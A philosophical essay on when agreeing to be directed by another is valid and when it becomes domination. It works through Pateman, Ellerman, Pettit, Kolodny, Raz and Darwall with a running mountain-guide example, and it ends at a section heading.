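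Pateman thought employment was similar. She argued that the contract puts workers under an employer's orders, which makes it possible to exploit them. Critics of capitalism often say the reverse, that workers are subordinate because employers exploit them. If Pateman is right, higher pay doesn't solve the problem, because a well-paid worker still has to obey.

SuperSummary's study guide to Pateman's *The Sexual Contract* sets out the usual liberal defence of employment. On this view, the worker and employer contract as free equals for a limited time, and the worker receives a wage rather than protection and sells her labour power rather than herself. Pateman doubted that wages are so different from protection, and she called the separation of labour power from the worker a fiction. She seems to be right about the separation, since a baker who buys four hours of an assistant's labour needs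 the assistant to be in the bakery for that time, doing what he says.

But the defence doesn't depend on this separation. A stronger argument is that the worker accepts orders for limited hours and purposes, and can resign. How much the right to resign protects the worker depends on what other jobs there are, and in a town with one factory it may not help much. Riley (2024), in *Trade, Piecework, and the Liberty Principle*, uses Mill's principles to defend voluntary agreements to pay workers by the piece, but in a labour market that is free, fair and competitive.

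Pateman's argument therefore supports the standing claim better than it supports the view that employment contracts are invalid. A worker can validly agree to be someone's subordinate from nine to five, but she is still his subordinate during those hours.

### Ellerman on people and shovels

Ellerman thinks employment contracts are invalid, however short the hours or good the pay. In a shorter piece, also called *Inalienable Rights*, he begins with the difference between people and things. If I rent you my shovel, I can stop deciding how to use it, and you become responsible for what you do with it. But if I rent you myself, I still have to decide whether to follow each instruction. Deciding to obey an order to dig is a way of deciding to dig, so I share responsibility for the hole.

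Ellerman's best evidence is the case of an employee who robs a bank with his employer. The employee can't escape punishment by saying that he was only a tool. Ellerman argues that the employee is just as responsible for his actions when the work is legal. Yet in that case the employer owns everything they produce and owes all the debts, as if the employee were only a tool. Because the employee can't actually transfer his responsibility, Ellerman concludes that the law accepts his obedience in place of that transfer, which he calls a fraud. He wants the people who work in a firm to be its members and to run it democratically.

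Ellerman traces the idea to religious arguments about conscience. The Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson argued that nobody can change his opinions just because another person wants him to, so nobody can transfer the right to judge for himself. This gives Ellerman a non-paternalist objection to slavery contracts. Mill would refuse to enforce the contract because of what it does to the slave's liberty, while Ellerman thinks there is nothing to enforce because the slave promised something she can't deliver.

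The weak point in Ellerman's argument is the claim that an employee promises to transfer his responsibility. The employee could be promising only to follow certain instructions and to let the employer own what they make, and he can do both. People can also share responsibility for making something without sharing its ownership. For example, a plumber is responsible for the boiler he fits in your house, but you own it. Ellerman shows that an obedient worker still makes decisions, but not that the worker's contract is impossible to keep.

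Even if Ellerman is right about employment, the climber's promise might be valid. He distinguishes alienation, in which people permanently hand over authority to someone who rules in his own name, from delegation, in which they entrust it to someone who acts for them. Medieval lawyers argued about which of these the Roman people had done when they gave power to the emperor. Ellerman thinks employment is alienation, because managers act for the firm's owners and not for the people they manage. The guide works for the climber he directs, but the porter who carries the tent takes direction from people who don't work for him.

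### La Boétie and willing servants

People can also come to want direction because they have lived under it. Étienne de La Boétie wrote about this around 1549 in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He asked why a million people obey a single tyrant whose only power is what they give him. He didn't think cowardice could explain it, because they outnumber him so heavily.

La Boétie thought people obey a tyrant partly out of habit, because those who grow up under one assume that their condition is natural. Games and spectacles also keep them amused, and thousands profit from serving the tyrant or someone who serves him. The courtiers nearest to him have to guess his wishes and adopt his tastes as their own. La Boétie's remedy was for people to stop supporting the tyrant, who would then fall like a statue without its base.

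In *La Boétie and Republican Liberty*, Saul Newman uses this account to criticize Pettit's republican theory. Newman thinks Pettit concentrates on what one agent can do to another and so misses how people's own habits and desires keep them under domination. If a tyrant's power comes from the people who obey him, they always have some freedom and can begin to recover the rest by refusing to obey. Newman trusts refusal and friendship between equals more than the laws and institutions Pettit relies on.

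A tyrant needs obedient subjects, but he doesn't need any particular one of them. He falls if everyone stops obeying at once, but he can execute and replace a single courtier who disobeys. Newman acknowledges that organising dissent raises practical problems, but he also suggests that all power relations might ultimately rest on free consent. This confuses consenting with obeying. By the four conditions, most of the subjects La Boétie describes never validly agreed to anything, since they had grown up knowing no other way to live and risked punishment if they refused.

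### Preferences formed under pressure

A person's wish to be directed further can sometimes be valid even if it comes from living under direction, because nearly all preferences come partly from other people. Pettigrew asks which of the preferences that people form under unjust social pressure can support valid consent. In one of his cases, a host offers a guest an ornament and really wants the guest to have it, but only because the host's family punished them for wanting anything for themselves. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than taking it after a threat. He has similar doubts about a patient who chooses dangerous surgery because everyone around her has always taught that a life without work is worthless.

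His third case is Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of pressure from society and a partner. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. Games that once seemed dull now seem to be a way of getting close to the child. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective. The pressure was unjust, but it gave Holt experience of parenthood and left Holt to decide what to think of it. By contrast, the generous host had little room to form a different preference, and the patient lacked the information she needed to form one.

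Two clients both want to hire the same mountain guide for a sixth summer. One has seen the maps, made some trips alone, and found that she enjoys the mountains more when someone else is in charge. The other wants the guide because he has told her for five years that she would get lost without him, and she has never had a chance to check. Both wishes are sincere, but the first client's is better evidence of what she would choose for herself.

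These cases are harder to tell apart in real life. Holt may have discovered what is good about being a parent, or may be making the best of something that can't be undone, and Holt might not know which. Pettigrew's distinction is also a matter of degree, so a surgeon can't always use it to decide whether to operate.

### Asking to be overruled

Some people with severe mental illness want to agree in advance to direction that they will later reject. In a self-binding directive, a patient who is well tells clinicians to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. The directive is meant to prevent her from withdrawing her agreement, although this seems to violate the condition that she must be able to withdraw.

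Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in late 2017. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77 percent said it was a good idea for people to want their advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Another 13 percent were neutral, and 10 percent said it was not a good idea.

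The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of these people gave in their own words. Of this group, 463 were in favour, 37 were ambivalent and 65 were against. Many gave more than one reason.

| Reason or concern | In favour | Ambivalent | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts their thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Their thinking is still valid when they are ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Problems with writing or using a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
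| Harm to rights, autonomy or self-respect | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |

One supporter, who already gives staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Others said they became suicidal when ill and were grateful afterwards to have survived. One opponent wrote that they were still human even when mad, and had a right to make bad decisions. Another enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, but expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway. Several people worried they might change their minds while well and forget to update the directive.

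These percentages probably don't represent everyone with bipolar disorder. Only 5.61 percent of the people on the mailing list, including carers, completed the survey, and those who gave reasons were mostly white, female and well educated. The question also didn't mention detention or forced treatment, and some people who said yes might have hesitated if it had. People answering a questionnaire about future episodes are probably fairly well at the time, so their answers may better reflect what people want when they write a directive than what they want when staff enforce it.

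Many respondents had experienced compulsory treatment, however. Among those who gave reasons, 36 percent of supporters had been detained at least once, compared with 25 percent of opponents. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the whole survey, also found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. So it would be hard to argue that the supporters didn't understand what they were asking for.

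Human rights bodies disagree about whether involuntary treatment is ever acceptable. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish both involuntary treatment and assessments of whether people have the mental capacity to decide. Gergel and colleagues think their results count against this position, because some patients want to use their autonomy to arrange involuntary treatment for themselves. Directives should still be optional, because some survey respondents opposed them.

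A directive can be valid if the condition about withdrawal requires only that a person be able to withdraw while she is capable of deciding. Most respondents seemed to assume that clinicians would use a directive only once the patient had lost that capacity. On that assumption, she could cancel it whenever she was well, unlike Mill's slave, who can't leave even though he is capable of deciding. During an episode, she has less control over her treatment than she would otherwise have, but the directive lets her influence what happens to her when she can't decide for herself.

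Such an agreement only works if someone can tell when the patient has lost the capacity to decide. Twelve respondents worried about this. A patient who says she is well enough to change her mind may be right, but if her psychiatrist disagrees, she may not get to decide.

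## How agreed direction differs from domination

A patient who signs a self-binding directive while she is well may later be unable to stop a psychiatrist who misuses it. Her agreement affects whether he has a right to treat her, which is a separate question from whether anyone can hold him to the directive's terms. Republican theorists of freedom think the second question matters more.

### The kind master and the key

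Simpson (2017) argues against the republican view in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, but first illustrates it with the case of a kind master who lets her slave do whatever he wants. She never interferes with him, but he can live as he likes only because she allows it, and she could change her mind tomorrow. Pettit concludes that she dominates him.

A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes him promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. One evening the man asks to have it back at once, and the friend refuses. Pettit thinks the friend has interfered with the man's choice but hasn't dominated him, because the friend is only following the man's own instructions.

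So domination and interference can each occur without the other. Pettit's test is whether the person subject to a power to interfere controls it, meaning that the other person can use it only on terms she imposes. If the friend kept the key for a day out of spite, or out of concern for the drinker's health, he would be dominating the drinker, even if he returned it at the same hour as under their agreement.

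The test is stricter than the story about the key suggests, because in Pettit's view a powerful person's goodwill or moral principles aren't enough to control his power. He could abandon them, so something outside him has to hold him back. But a promise restrains the friend only as long as he cares about keeping it. To pass the test, the drinker must have some other remedy, such as calling a locksmith to open his own cabinet. Similarly, a guide's promise to turn back whenever his client asks gives her little control over him if he could break it without consequence.

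Pettit used to say that a power to interfere was dominating if it was "arbitrary", and he now says "uncontrolled". He explains that by "arbitrary" he meant a power that nothing checks. Some readers thought he meant a power that someone uses badly, which would have put a moral judgement into his definition of freedom. A guide has uncontrolled power over his client if she can't influence him, replace him or call on anyone who can, even if he decides everything for good reasons and so isn't arbitrary in the ordinary sense of the word.

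### Why agreeing once is not enough

Initial consent doesn't pass this test by itself, because the power lasts long after the promise is made. Suppose the slave had sold himself to the kind master after careful thought, with several good jobs on offer. From then on, he would depend on her goodwill as much as any other slave. So besides Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery, a republican can object that nothing restrains the buyer.

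Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, assumes that a hindrance reduces a person's freedom even if she welcomes it. In his paper on Kolodny, Pettit supports welfare laws partly because they stop people from using someone's poverty to extract a contract under which they are likely to dominate her. This reason for the laws holds only if a person can be dominated under a contract she has signed.

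Consent can still be part of what gives someone control. The drinker's instruction sets the terms on which his friend may refuse him, and he can get the key back by asking and waiting a day. If he instead tells the friend to keep it for a year, whatever he says in the meantime, he has still set the terms but can no longer change them. Whether the friend dominates him then seems to depend on whether he can hold the friend to the year. If the friend could decide to keep the key for another six months, the drinker would be at the friend's mercy.

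The climber's control over her guide changes during the day. She can dismiss him at the hut, but she can't safely do without him on the glacier. Even there, the law and his fear of losing his licence restrain him. Pettit allows for this variation because he treats domination as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how difficult or risky it would be for the stronger person to interfere.

Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on someone's power to interfere. The test applies to what he calls basic liberties, the choices that matter most in a society, such as speaking, moving house and changing jobs. A client who follows her guide's route seems to pass if she will tell him over dinner that he was wrong, but not if she laughs at his jokes because she is afraid he will leave her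 behind tomorrow.

### Berlin's doors and Goldwater's jail

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a person's options to doors, and thought she was free in a choice if nobody had closed any of them. Pettit replies that there might be a doorkeeper who can shut the doors whenever he likes, in which case she can walk through them only because he lets her.

Carter and Kramer define freedom as the absence of interference, and think they can still explain why a kind master's slave is unfree. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater 2020) summarises their reply, which is that the master would interfere with the slave in some circumstances, for example if he stopped being subservient. His unfreedom then depends on how likely the master is to interfere. Carter and Kramer accept this, but Pettit doesn't, because he thinks a slave is unfree by definition.

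Kramer describes a giant who could overpower everyone nearby but lives alone, foraging and meditating, so the chance that he will interfere with anyone is close to zero. Kramer says the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free.

If a climber's guide has never abandoned a client in forty years, he is very unlikely to start today, so by the probability view she is about as free on the glacier as she would be if he couldn't leave. Pettit would also want to know what happens to guides who abandon their clients, because the guide's record is good evidence that she is safe but doesn't give her any control over him.

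Goldwater thinks Carter and Kramer should not have conceded that a slave could escape actual interference. A prisoner who sits still in his cell never touches the walls, yet they restrict him all day. A law also makes someone unfree to do what it forbids, even if she obeys it and never meets a policeman. Goldwater therefore holds that a master always interferes with his slave, just as a cell always interferes with its prisoner.

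This argument is convincing about slavery, where laws about runaways might confine people as cell walls do. It is less convincing about the worker in Pettit's election example, at least if her boss has no rule against her opinions and no wish to punish her, because nothing comparable then stops her from saying what she thinks. If her position is still objectionable, the reason seems to be that her boss could quickly create such an obstacle.

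### Three masters

Simpson argues that if Pettit's test were right, nobody could ever be free. He imagines a slave and three masters, any two of whom could together overpower the slave. In one version, the first master wants to interfere, but the other two are kind and refuse to help her. In the other, all three are kind.

| | If nobody changes her mind | If one kind master turns hostile | If two kind masters turn hostile |
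|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile master, two kind | One is willing, so the slave is safe | Two are willing, so they can interfere | Three are willing, so they can interfere |
| Three kind masters | None is willing, so the slave is safe | One is willing, so he is still safe | Two are willing, so they can interfere |

In the first version, each kind master dominates the slave, because he would suffer interference if either changed her mind. Oddly, the hostile master doesn't dominate him, since she is already willing to interfere but can't do so alone.

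In the second version, it would take two changes of mind to harm the slave. Simpson thinks the masters still dominate him, because it would be sensible for him to stay in their favour, and Pettit treats a need to ingratiate oneself as a sign of unfreedom. Simpson also describes a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that upper castes use. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for this. Even if every villager has now sincerely rejected caste, only their convictions protect him, and Pettit says that convictions aren't enough.

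The same is true of anyone who lives near other people. The four strangers sharing the climber's hut could tie her up if they decided to, and even if the warden could stop them, he could choose to help them instead.

Pettit could reply that only a single will can dominate, either that of a person or that of an organised body such as a company, so the three kind masters don't dominate anyone, because none of them can interfere alone. Simpson answers that Pettit needs unorganised groups to have power too, because he relies on ordinary citizens to keep the state from dominating them, in the last resort by revolution, and no citizen can carry out a revolution alone. Similarly, holidaymakers on a beach may be able to rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain, even though none of them could do it alone and they haven't formed the chain yet. If citizens have a joint power to resist the state, then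 the masters also have one to interfere with the slave.

Kolodny makes a similar objection, and Pettit answers both objections by separating two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* some agent to interfere with you now if it wants to, or only possible *that* people will one day form such an agent. The first is domination, while the second is a risk to worry about in proportion to its likelihood. Suppose you walk into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate you if each knows that the others would back him if he told you to get out, but not yet if each thinks he would be on his own.

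Pettit describes the citizens who restrain a government as a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting and challenging officials in court. None of these is a plan for persecuting a neighbour. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but those rules don't give them a way to attack cyclists together. He thinks La Boétie made a related mistake, because a tyrant's subjects may have no plan for disobeying that lets each of them count on the others.

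This is a fairly good answer to Simpson, though it makes the slave's freedom depend on what his masters expect of one another. If they own him jointly and settle things by majority vote, the vote gives them a ready plan, and they dominate him however kind they are. If they were just as strong but had no vote, perhaps they wouldn't dominate him. Simpson sees no good reason to treat a group so differently from an individual, since an attack by a group is at least as bad.

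The distinction between an agreement people could make and one they can rely on is still useful in working life. Ten employers in a valley could agree never to hire a porter who had complained about one of them. Simpson reasons that Pettit's test implies they already dominate every porter. Pettit's own view is that they dominate the porters only once each employer can count on the others to honour the blacklist. An inspector with limited time would do better to look for an actual blacklist than to investigate every group of employers that could form one.

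### A mugger in the park

A mugger who points a gun at a woman in a park clearly seems to dominate her. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, thinks this case is a problem for Pettit's account of domination. If the mugger dominates only the person he is threatening, domination seems no different from interference. If having the power to shoot someone is enough, he also dominates everyone else he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. Pettit narrows this by requiring the mugger to have the gun with him and to be aware of his potential victim. But the sunbather would still count as dominated, just as the woman does, as soon as the mugger saw him.

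Gädeke argues that domination requires social norms and practices that systematically give some people power and leave others exposed to it. If the police would arrest a mugger as soon as they found him, he is dangerous but dominates nobody. In a society that tolerates the mugging of women, he dominates every woman he has noticed in the park but none of the men, although he could shoot them too. Women he hasn't noticed suffer what Gädeke calls systemic domination, because the same norms deny them equal standing whether or not a mugger is present. People who would never mug anyone help maintain his power by going along with those norms.

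On this view, a mountain guide who stops halfway across a glacier and demands double his fee has robbed his client but not dominated her, if a court would make him repay it and his guild would expel him. A guide who works where the courts never believe porters dominates his porters, even if he has always paid them properly.

Pettit still thinks that a mugger can dominate by exploiting a chance opportunity. In his view, sexist norms or bad employment laws make domination easier but don't themselves dominate anyone. The dispute is partly about what to call "domination", since both philosophers condemn robbery and sexism. But Gädeke is right that the two kinds of wrong need different remedies. Punishing the greedy guide may be enough in his case, whereas punishing one dishonest employer of porters would leave the others free to do the same. Pettit's view seems closer to how the client would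 describe her half hour on the glacier.

Gädeke also discusses Schmidt, who argues in an article about gun control that giving people equal means of threatening each other may result in "mutual domination". If so, arming a mugging victim won't make her free, since she and the mugger may end up at each other's mercy. Gädeke agrees that such a balance may leave domination in place but doubts that it is mutual, because in a sexist society a woman with a gun still has less standing than the man pointing one at her.

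Clients and guides often have power over each other too. A guide could leave his client on the ice, and she could ruin him with a false complaint. Each may behave well out of fear of the other, but fear is a poor substitute for a complaints board that would find out who was telling the truth.

### Kolodny on inferiors

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny defends his view that inferiority is the deeper complaint and says that republicans have described the problem badly. Pettit replies that slavery is wrong for many reasons at once, so both sides can use it as an example while objecting to different things. He thinks that someone under a master chiefly minds the master's power over them, more than their lower rank.

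The two views can lead to different conclusions when the stronger person doesn't want the power. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if the problem were subordination, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well disposed towards her, perhaps even regretting his power, but if the problem is domination, the law has to change.

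Pettit's objection is a little unfair to Kolodny. In the account Pettit himself quotes, Kolodny says that a weaker person submits if she feels grateful to a stronger one for not using his power. So if Nora were thankful that her husband was so considerate, she would still be subordinate to him. She would escape subordination only if she felt no fear or gratitude and didn't behave as if she did. Pettit's better objection is that Kolodny's view seems to make it partly Nora's job to free herself by being defiant, and partly her fault if she can't.

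The two views also differ about organisations. Kolodny thinks only a human being can rank above another, so a company's managers can subordinate its workers but the company itself can't. The company can still dominate them. Suppose a board in another country can close a worker's factory, and she has never met any of the board's members. Pettit can object directly to the board's power over her. Kolodny would need to find particular people who rank above her, and he thinks subordination requires a genuine relationship with them.

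In other cases, a person is subordinated without being dominated. Kolodny counts having less influence over third parties, or receiving less respect for no good reason, as ways of being inferior. A junior guide may have a secure contract, and his senior partner may have no control over his pay or job. But if the clients speak only to the partner and leave the junior to carry the bags, he has a complaint that Pettit's theory doesn't cover.

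Kolodny would help the climber's daughter more, because she was worried about rank. He offers several conditions under which officials can have power over citizens without being their superiors. They should use their power only for impersonal reasons, live under their own decisions, and answer to the citizens without the citizens having to answer to them in the same way. The guide largely meets these conditions. He called off the climb because of a cloud, had to turn back himself, and could lose his client's business over it. Pettit objects that Kolodny doesn't make clear whether anything has to force officials to meet such conditions. If a guide meets them only because he is decent, a republican will say that his client has been lucky.

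### Leaving, objecting and outside rules

A directed person can try to control a director by leaving, by challenging his decisions, or by relying on rules that someone else enforces. The right to leave is the simplest of these checks, and it seems to have curbed abuse in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues.

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that many employers run a kind of government, giving orders and punishing disobedience without being accountable to the people they govern. She thinks workers' freedom to quit doesn't refute this, because Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

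Someone who thinks being able to quit protects workers could reply that they can usually change jobs more easily than Italians could change countries, and that governments can make it easier still. Suppose a woman earns 500 a week and would need ten weeks to find an equally good job. Being fired would lose her 5,000, so her boss could seriously threaten her. If unemployment benefit paid her 400 a week, she would lose only 1,000. If vacancies were so plentiful that she could start elsewhere after a day, she would lose 100. Pettit accepts that people may not need protection against relatively trivial penalties, so if the loss were small enough, the boss's power to fire her would no longer be a reason to fear him.

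This reply is partly right, but quitting doesn't undo what happened before she left, and a foreign worker may lose her visa along with her job. Anderson's point is also stronger if all the other employers have the same power, because the worker can then choose her boss but not how much power he has. Being free to quit is also of little use when she urgently needs to get away, as on a glacier.

Contestation means challenging a decision through the courts, the press or protest, and it doesn't require anyone to leave. Pettit discusses it mainly as a way for citizens to control the state. Citizens can't all get the laws they want, so he proposes a "tough-luck test". The system should give people who lose a decision reason to think that they were unlucky, and that those in charge weren't hostile or indifferent to them.

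The same test works well enough in a factory. A man who has to work on Christmas Day can put it down to bad luck if the rota goes by turns, the workers helped to design it, and he can appeal. If the foreman picks names, the man may wonder whether he was picked because he had annoyed the foreman. He can contest the decision only if someone has the power to change the rota and he can complain without losing his job, so a suggestion box isn't enough.

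A client who has agreed to follow a guide's orders on a glacier has to make most of her objections before or after the trip, because the guide can't stop to consider them there. Outside rules help in such cases. Pettit wants criminal law to protect everyone, and contract law to let people sue those who break agreements with them. He also wants special protection for people in weak positions, through both rules that others enforce, such as workplace law, and rights they can use themselves, such as divorcing a spouse or joining a union.

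These rules restrain the guide even when his client can't. But she doesn't control the rules by herself, and the people who enforce them need restraining too. Pettit's answer is that citizens should share control of the laws equally. He also admits that law can't stop every kind of bullying or mockery, and that it works only if people are brave enough to insist on their rights. A foreign porter who has no vote and is afraid of the police gets rather little from shared control of the laws or from his legal rights.

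In the last of the table's four arrangements, an employer owns the only factory in a town and can fire anyone at will, but has never punished anybody. The key-holder is the most certain of the four power-holders to interfere, but the drinker can do something about that interference more easily than the people under the other three arrangements can.

| Arrangement | Is there interference? | Was there consent? | Who controls the power? | Can the directed person end it? |
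|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide whom the client can dismiss | Yes, when he refuses to lead her on | Yes, at the hut | The client while she can safely dismiss him; on the glacier mainly the guide, within limits set by the law and his guild | Yes, at the next safe place |
| Friend with the key | Yes, for a day after each request | Yes, and it set the terms | The drinker, if he can hold his friend to the terms | Yes, with 24 hours' notice |
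| Kind master | No, in Pettit's view; yes, in Goldwater's | No, and it wouldn't be enough if there had been | The master | No, only the master can |
| Sole employer in a town | Not so far, unless the power to fire already counts | Yes, but with poor alternatives | The employer, except where a union or the law restrains him | Yes on paper, but she may have to leave town |

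## Whose judgement and whose action it is

A client who can dismiss her guide has some control over him, but until she does, she goes where he tells her. Wolff (1970) argued in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* that someone who obeys in this way has stopped governing herself, whether or not anything restrains the person giving the orders. If he was right, a client who obeys even an excellent guide gives up her autonomy for the day.

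### Wolff's argument

It goes roughly like this:

1. People can choose what they do and can reason about their choices, so they are responsible for their actions.
2. Anyone who is responsible in this way has a duty to take responsibility, which means working out for herself what she ought to do and making the final decision.
3. Authority is a right to be obeyed, and obeying someone means doing what he says because he says it.
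4. A person who does something because someone said so has let him make the final decision.
5. So nobody can accept another person's authority and also fulfil the duty to take responsibility.

Wolff used "autonomy" to mean taking full responsibility for what one does. He concluded that no state has a right to be obeyed, but he didn't think this was a reason to break the law. He followed British laws on holiday in Britain out of prudence and because he valued order, and he thought an autonomous American would follow American laws for the same reasons.

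By Wolff's definition, much of what looks like obedience isn't. On a sinking ship, a passenger may follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats because everyone else is following them and confusion would be dangerous. She would have done the same if another passenger had started shouting orders and people had listened, so she isn't accepting the captain's authority. The climber could likewise turn round because she thinks two people shouldn't argue on a glacier. She would then keep her autonomy in Wolff's sense, even though the guide got her to do something she wouldn't otherwise have done. So a person can be under someone's power-over and still be autonomous, even on Wolff's strict view of autonomy.

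The second premise is the weak point. Wolff says that it is reasonable to give up his independence of judgement about his health when he puts himself in his doctor's care. He even wonders whether it is ever reasonable to keep that independence in a world full of technical expertise. But if the duty to decide for oneself gives way to a doctor's knowledge, it might also give way to a guide's or a government's, and Wolff needs a reason why it never does.

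He could reply that doctors don't command anyone. Owens, in *What is the Problem with Authority*, calls talk of doctor's orders "a grumpy metaphor", because patients follow advice. This reply would save the argument about the state, but a patient who takes whatever the doctor recommends has still stopped judging for himself.

Wolff is more convincing when he says that people can give up their autonomy but not their responsibility. A man who decides to do whatever his master says is still responsible for what he does, and Ellerman uses the same idea to argue against the employment contract.

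### Raz's reply

Joseph Raz thought that a person could let someone else decide and still act on her own reasons. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities exist to serve the people under them.

The climber has reasons to avoid storms and crevasses whether or not she hires a guide. According to Raz's *normal justification thesis*, the usual way to establish the guide's authority over her is to show that she would probably act on those reasons better if she accepted his orders as binding than if she judged each slope herself. His orders should also be based on her reasons, not on his own wish to get home early.

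Raz also thought that an authority's directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) quotes his phrase that the directive is "not to be added to all other relevant reasons". Raz called such a directive a *pre-emptive* reason. One of his examples is a dispute that two people take to an arbitrator, expecting him to weigh their arguments and settle the matter. If they then weighed the same arguments again, counting his decision as one more reason, they might as well not have asked him. On the mountain, the guide has already thought about the cloud, so if the client treats the cloud and his order as separate reasons for turning back, she counts the cloud twice.

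Raz exempted some matters, because deciding them ourselves can be more important than deciding them well. *The Service Conception* lists this "independence condition" among his requirements for authority. A friend might choose a better husband for the climber than she would herself, but that doesn't give the friend authority over whom she marries. Similarly, the guide may know best which ridge is safe but have no authority over whether the climber spends her savings on climbing.

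Raz can reply to Wolff that the climber does take responsibility, because she judges whether this guide deserves to be followed on this mountain. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that even if Raz is right, authority and autonomy still conflict, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. This fits the climber, who stops deciding each question for herself and in return does better at what she was trying to do. Wolff could fairly say that she has given something up.

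### Overruling a better judge

How much she gains depends on how her judgement compares with his. Suppose that over many trips they face 1,000 choices between going on and turning back, and that one option is right each time. On her own, she would get 700 right, and he would get 850. If she always follows him, she makes the right decision 850 times. If she overrules him whenever they disagree, she is following her own judgement every time, so she makes the right decision only 700 times.

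If their mistakes are independent of each other, the choices divide like this:

| | Guide right | Guide wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Climber right | 595 | 105 |
| Climber wrong | 255 | 45 |

They disagree 360 times, and he is right in 255 of those cases, or 71 percent. To beat 85 percent, she has to find some of the 105 cases in which he is wrong and she is right. She gains one right decision each time she overrules him correctly and loses one each time she does so mistakenly, so overruling him helps only if she is right more than half the times she does it.

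Feeling sure may not be a good enough reason for her to overrule him. Suppose she feels sure in 80 of the 105 cases where she is right, and in 100 of the 255 where he is. Her confidence is informative, since she feels it about twice as often when she is right. But if she overrules him whenever she feels sure, she gains 80 and loses 100, and ends up with 830. Because he is right in so many more of their disagreements, she needs a sign that is at least 2.4 times as common when he is wrong as when he is right.

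She might have such a sign if she sometimes sees things he can't, such as a crack in the snow behind him. If she sees something like that in 60 of the 105 cases in which only she is right, and in 20 of the 255 in which only he is right, overruling him in those cases brings the total to 890. A perfect sign would bring it to 955 and no higher, because their disagreements wouldn't reveal the 45 cases in which both are wrong.

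Raz allowed for something like the crack by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction, the mistake is clear even if he is off by only a half. An error of thousands could go unnoticed unless someone redid the sum. A client can make an exception for clear mistakes and otherwise follow her guide, because she can spot a clear mistake without reassessing the slope.

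The figures also count every mistake equally. A wrong decision to go on may kill them both, while a wrong decision to turn back wastes an afternoon. If nearly all of the guide's 150 mistakes are needless retreats, following him is safer than 85 percent suggests. But a client who has saved for years to reach this summit may mind those retreats more than the guide does.

It is also unclear how the climber would learn that her guide is right 85 percent of the time. Raz required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises his theory on the basis of that condition. After a retreat, the climber may never find out what would have happened higher up. She can check the guide's licence and ask his other clients, but they didn't find out either. The same arithmetic applies to someone who takes advice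 from an AI assistant, and it is just as hard for them to learn how often the assistant is right.

If the two numbers are roughly right, following the guide gives the climber more power to bring about one outcome she cares about, getting these decisions right, but less say in each decision. This is some evidence against the balance claim that direction always leaves a person with less power overall. The brother can still say that she would rather use her own judgement and sometimes be wrong, and Raz would agree with him on some questions.

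### What makes the expert the boss

Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher, objects that people don't gain a right to issue directives just because following them brings better results. The political philosopher David Estlund makes a similar complaint about experts in politics: "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" (quoted in Peter 2019, *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*).

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall imagines a financial expert who knows how he should save for retirement. He would do better by simply following her directives than by treating them as advice, and he has no good reason not to follow them. Yet if he ignored her and bought a boat, he would be foolish but would not have disobeyed anyone. Darwall argues that helping someone comply better with their own reasons is a reason "of the wrong kind" for having authority over them.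 He thinks a directive binds someone only if the person issuing it has the standing to hold them to account. That standing has to come from a relationship in which people can make claims on one another, as when citizens elect a government.

Raz agreed that the financial expert has no authority over Darwall, but he didn't see how this counted against his theory. Once she has named a pension fund, and Darwall believes her because she is an expert, he knows as well as she does which fund to choose, so he no longer needs to treat her word as binding to choose well. As McBride points out, this argument works only if Darwall can know that she knows better, since otherwise he couldn't learn from her which fund is best. Raz concluded that expertise supports a right to direct people only together with something else, such as a need for them to coordinate.

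The guide's orders on the ridge meet that condition. When he says "move now", it isn't enough to believe that the moment is a good one, because they have to move together and somebody has to choose when.

Peter argues that expertise can be one ground of authority, though she doesn't think it is always necessary. In her example, a panicking flight attendant yells random instructions that happen to empty a burning plane. The passengers do well to follow him, but he has no legitimate authority, because he has no idea what he is doing. Peter also thinks Darwall is right to stress accountability in politics, where people can often reasonably dispute who the experts are.

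This dispute matters less when someone has agreed to be directed. An experienced alpinist who passes the climber on the path and tells her to go home may well be right, but she doesn't wrong him by carrying on. Her guide could complain if she ignored the same instruction from him, because she promised to follow his directions. That promise gives him the standing that Darwall asks for, and his skill explains why it was sensible to make. The alpinist's advice doesn't change her duties, so she can take it without giving up any normative power.

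### The deferential wife

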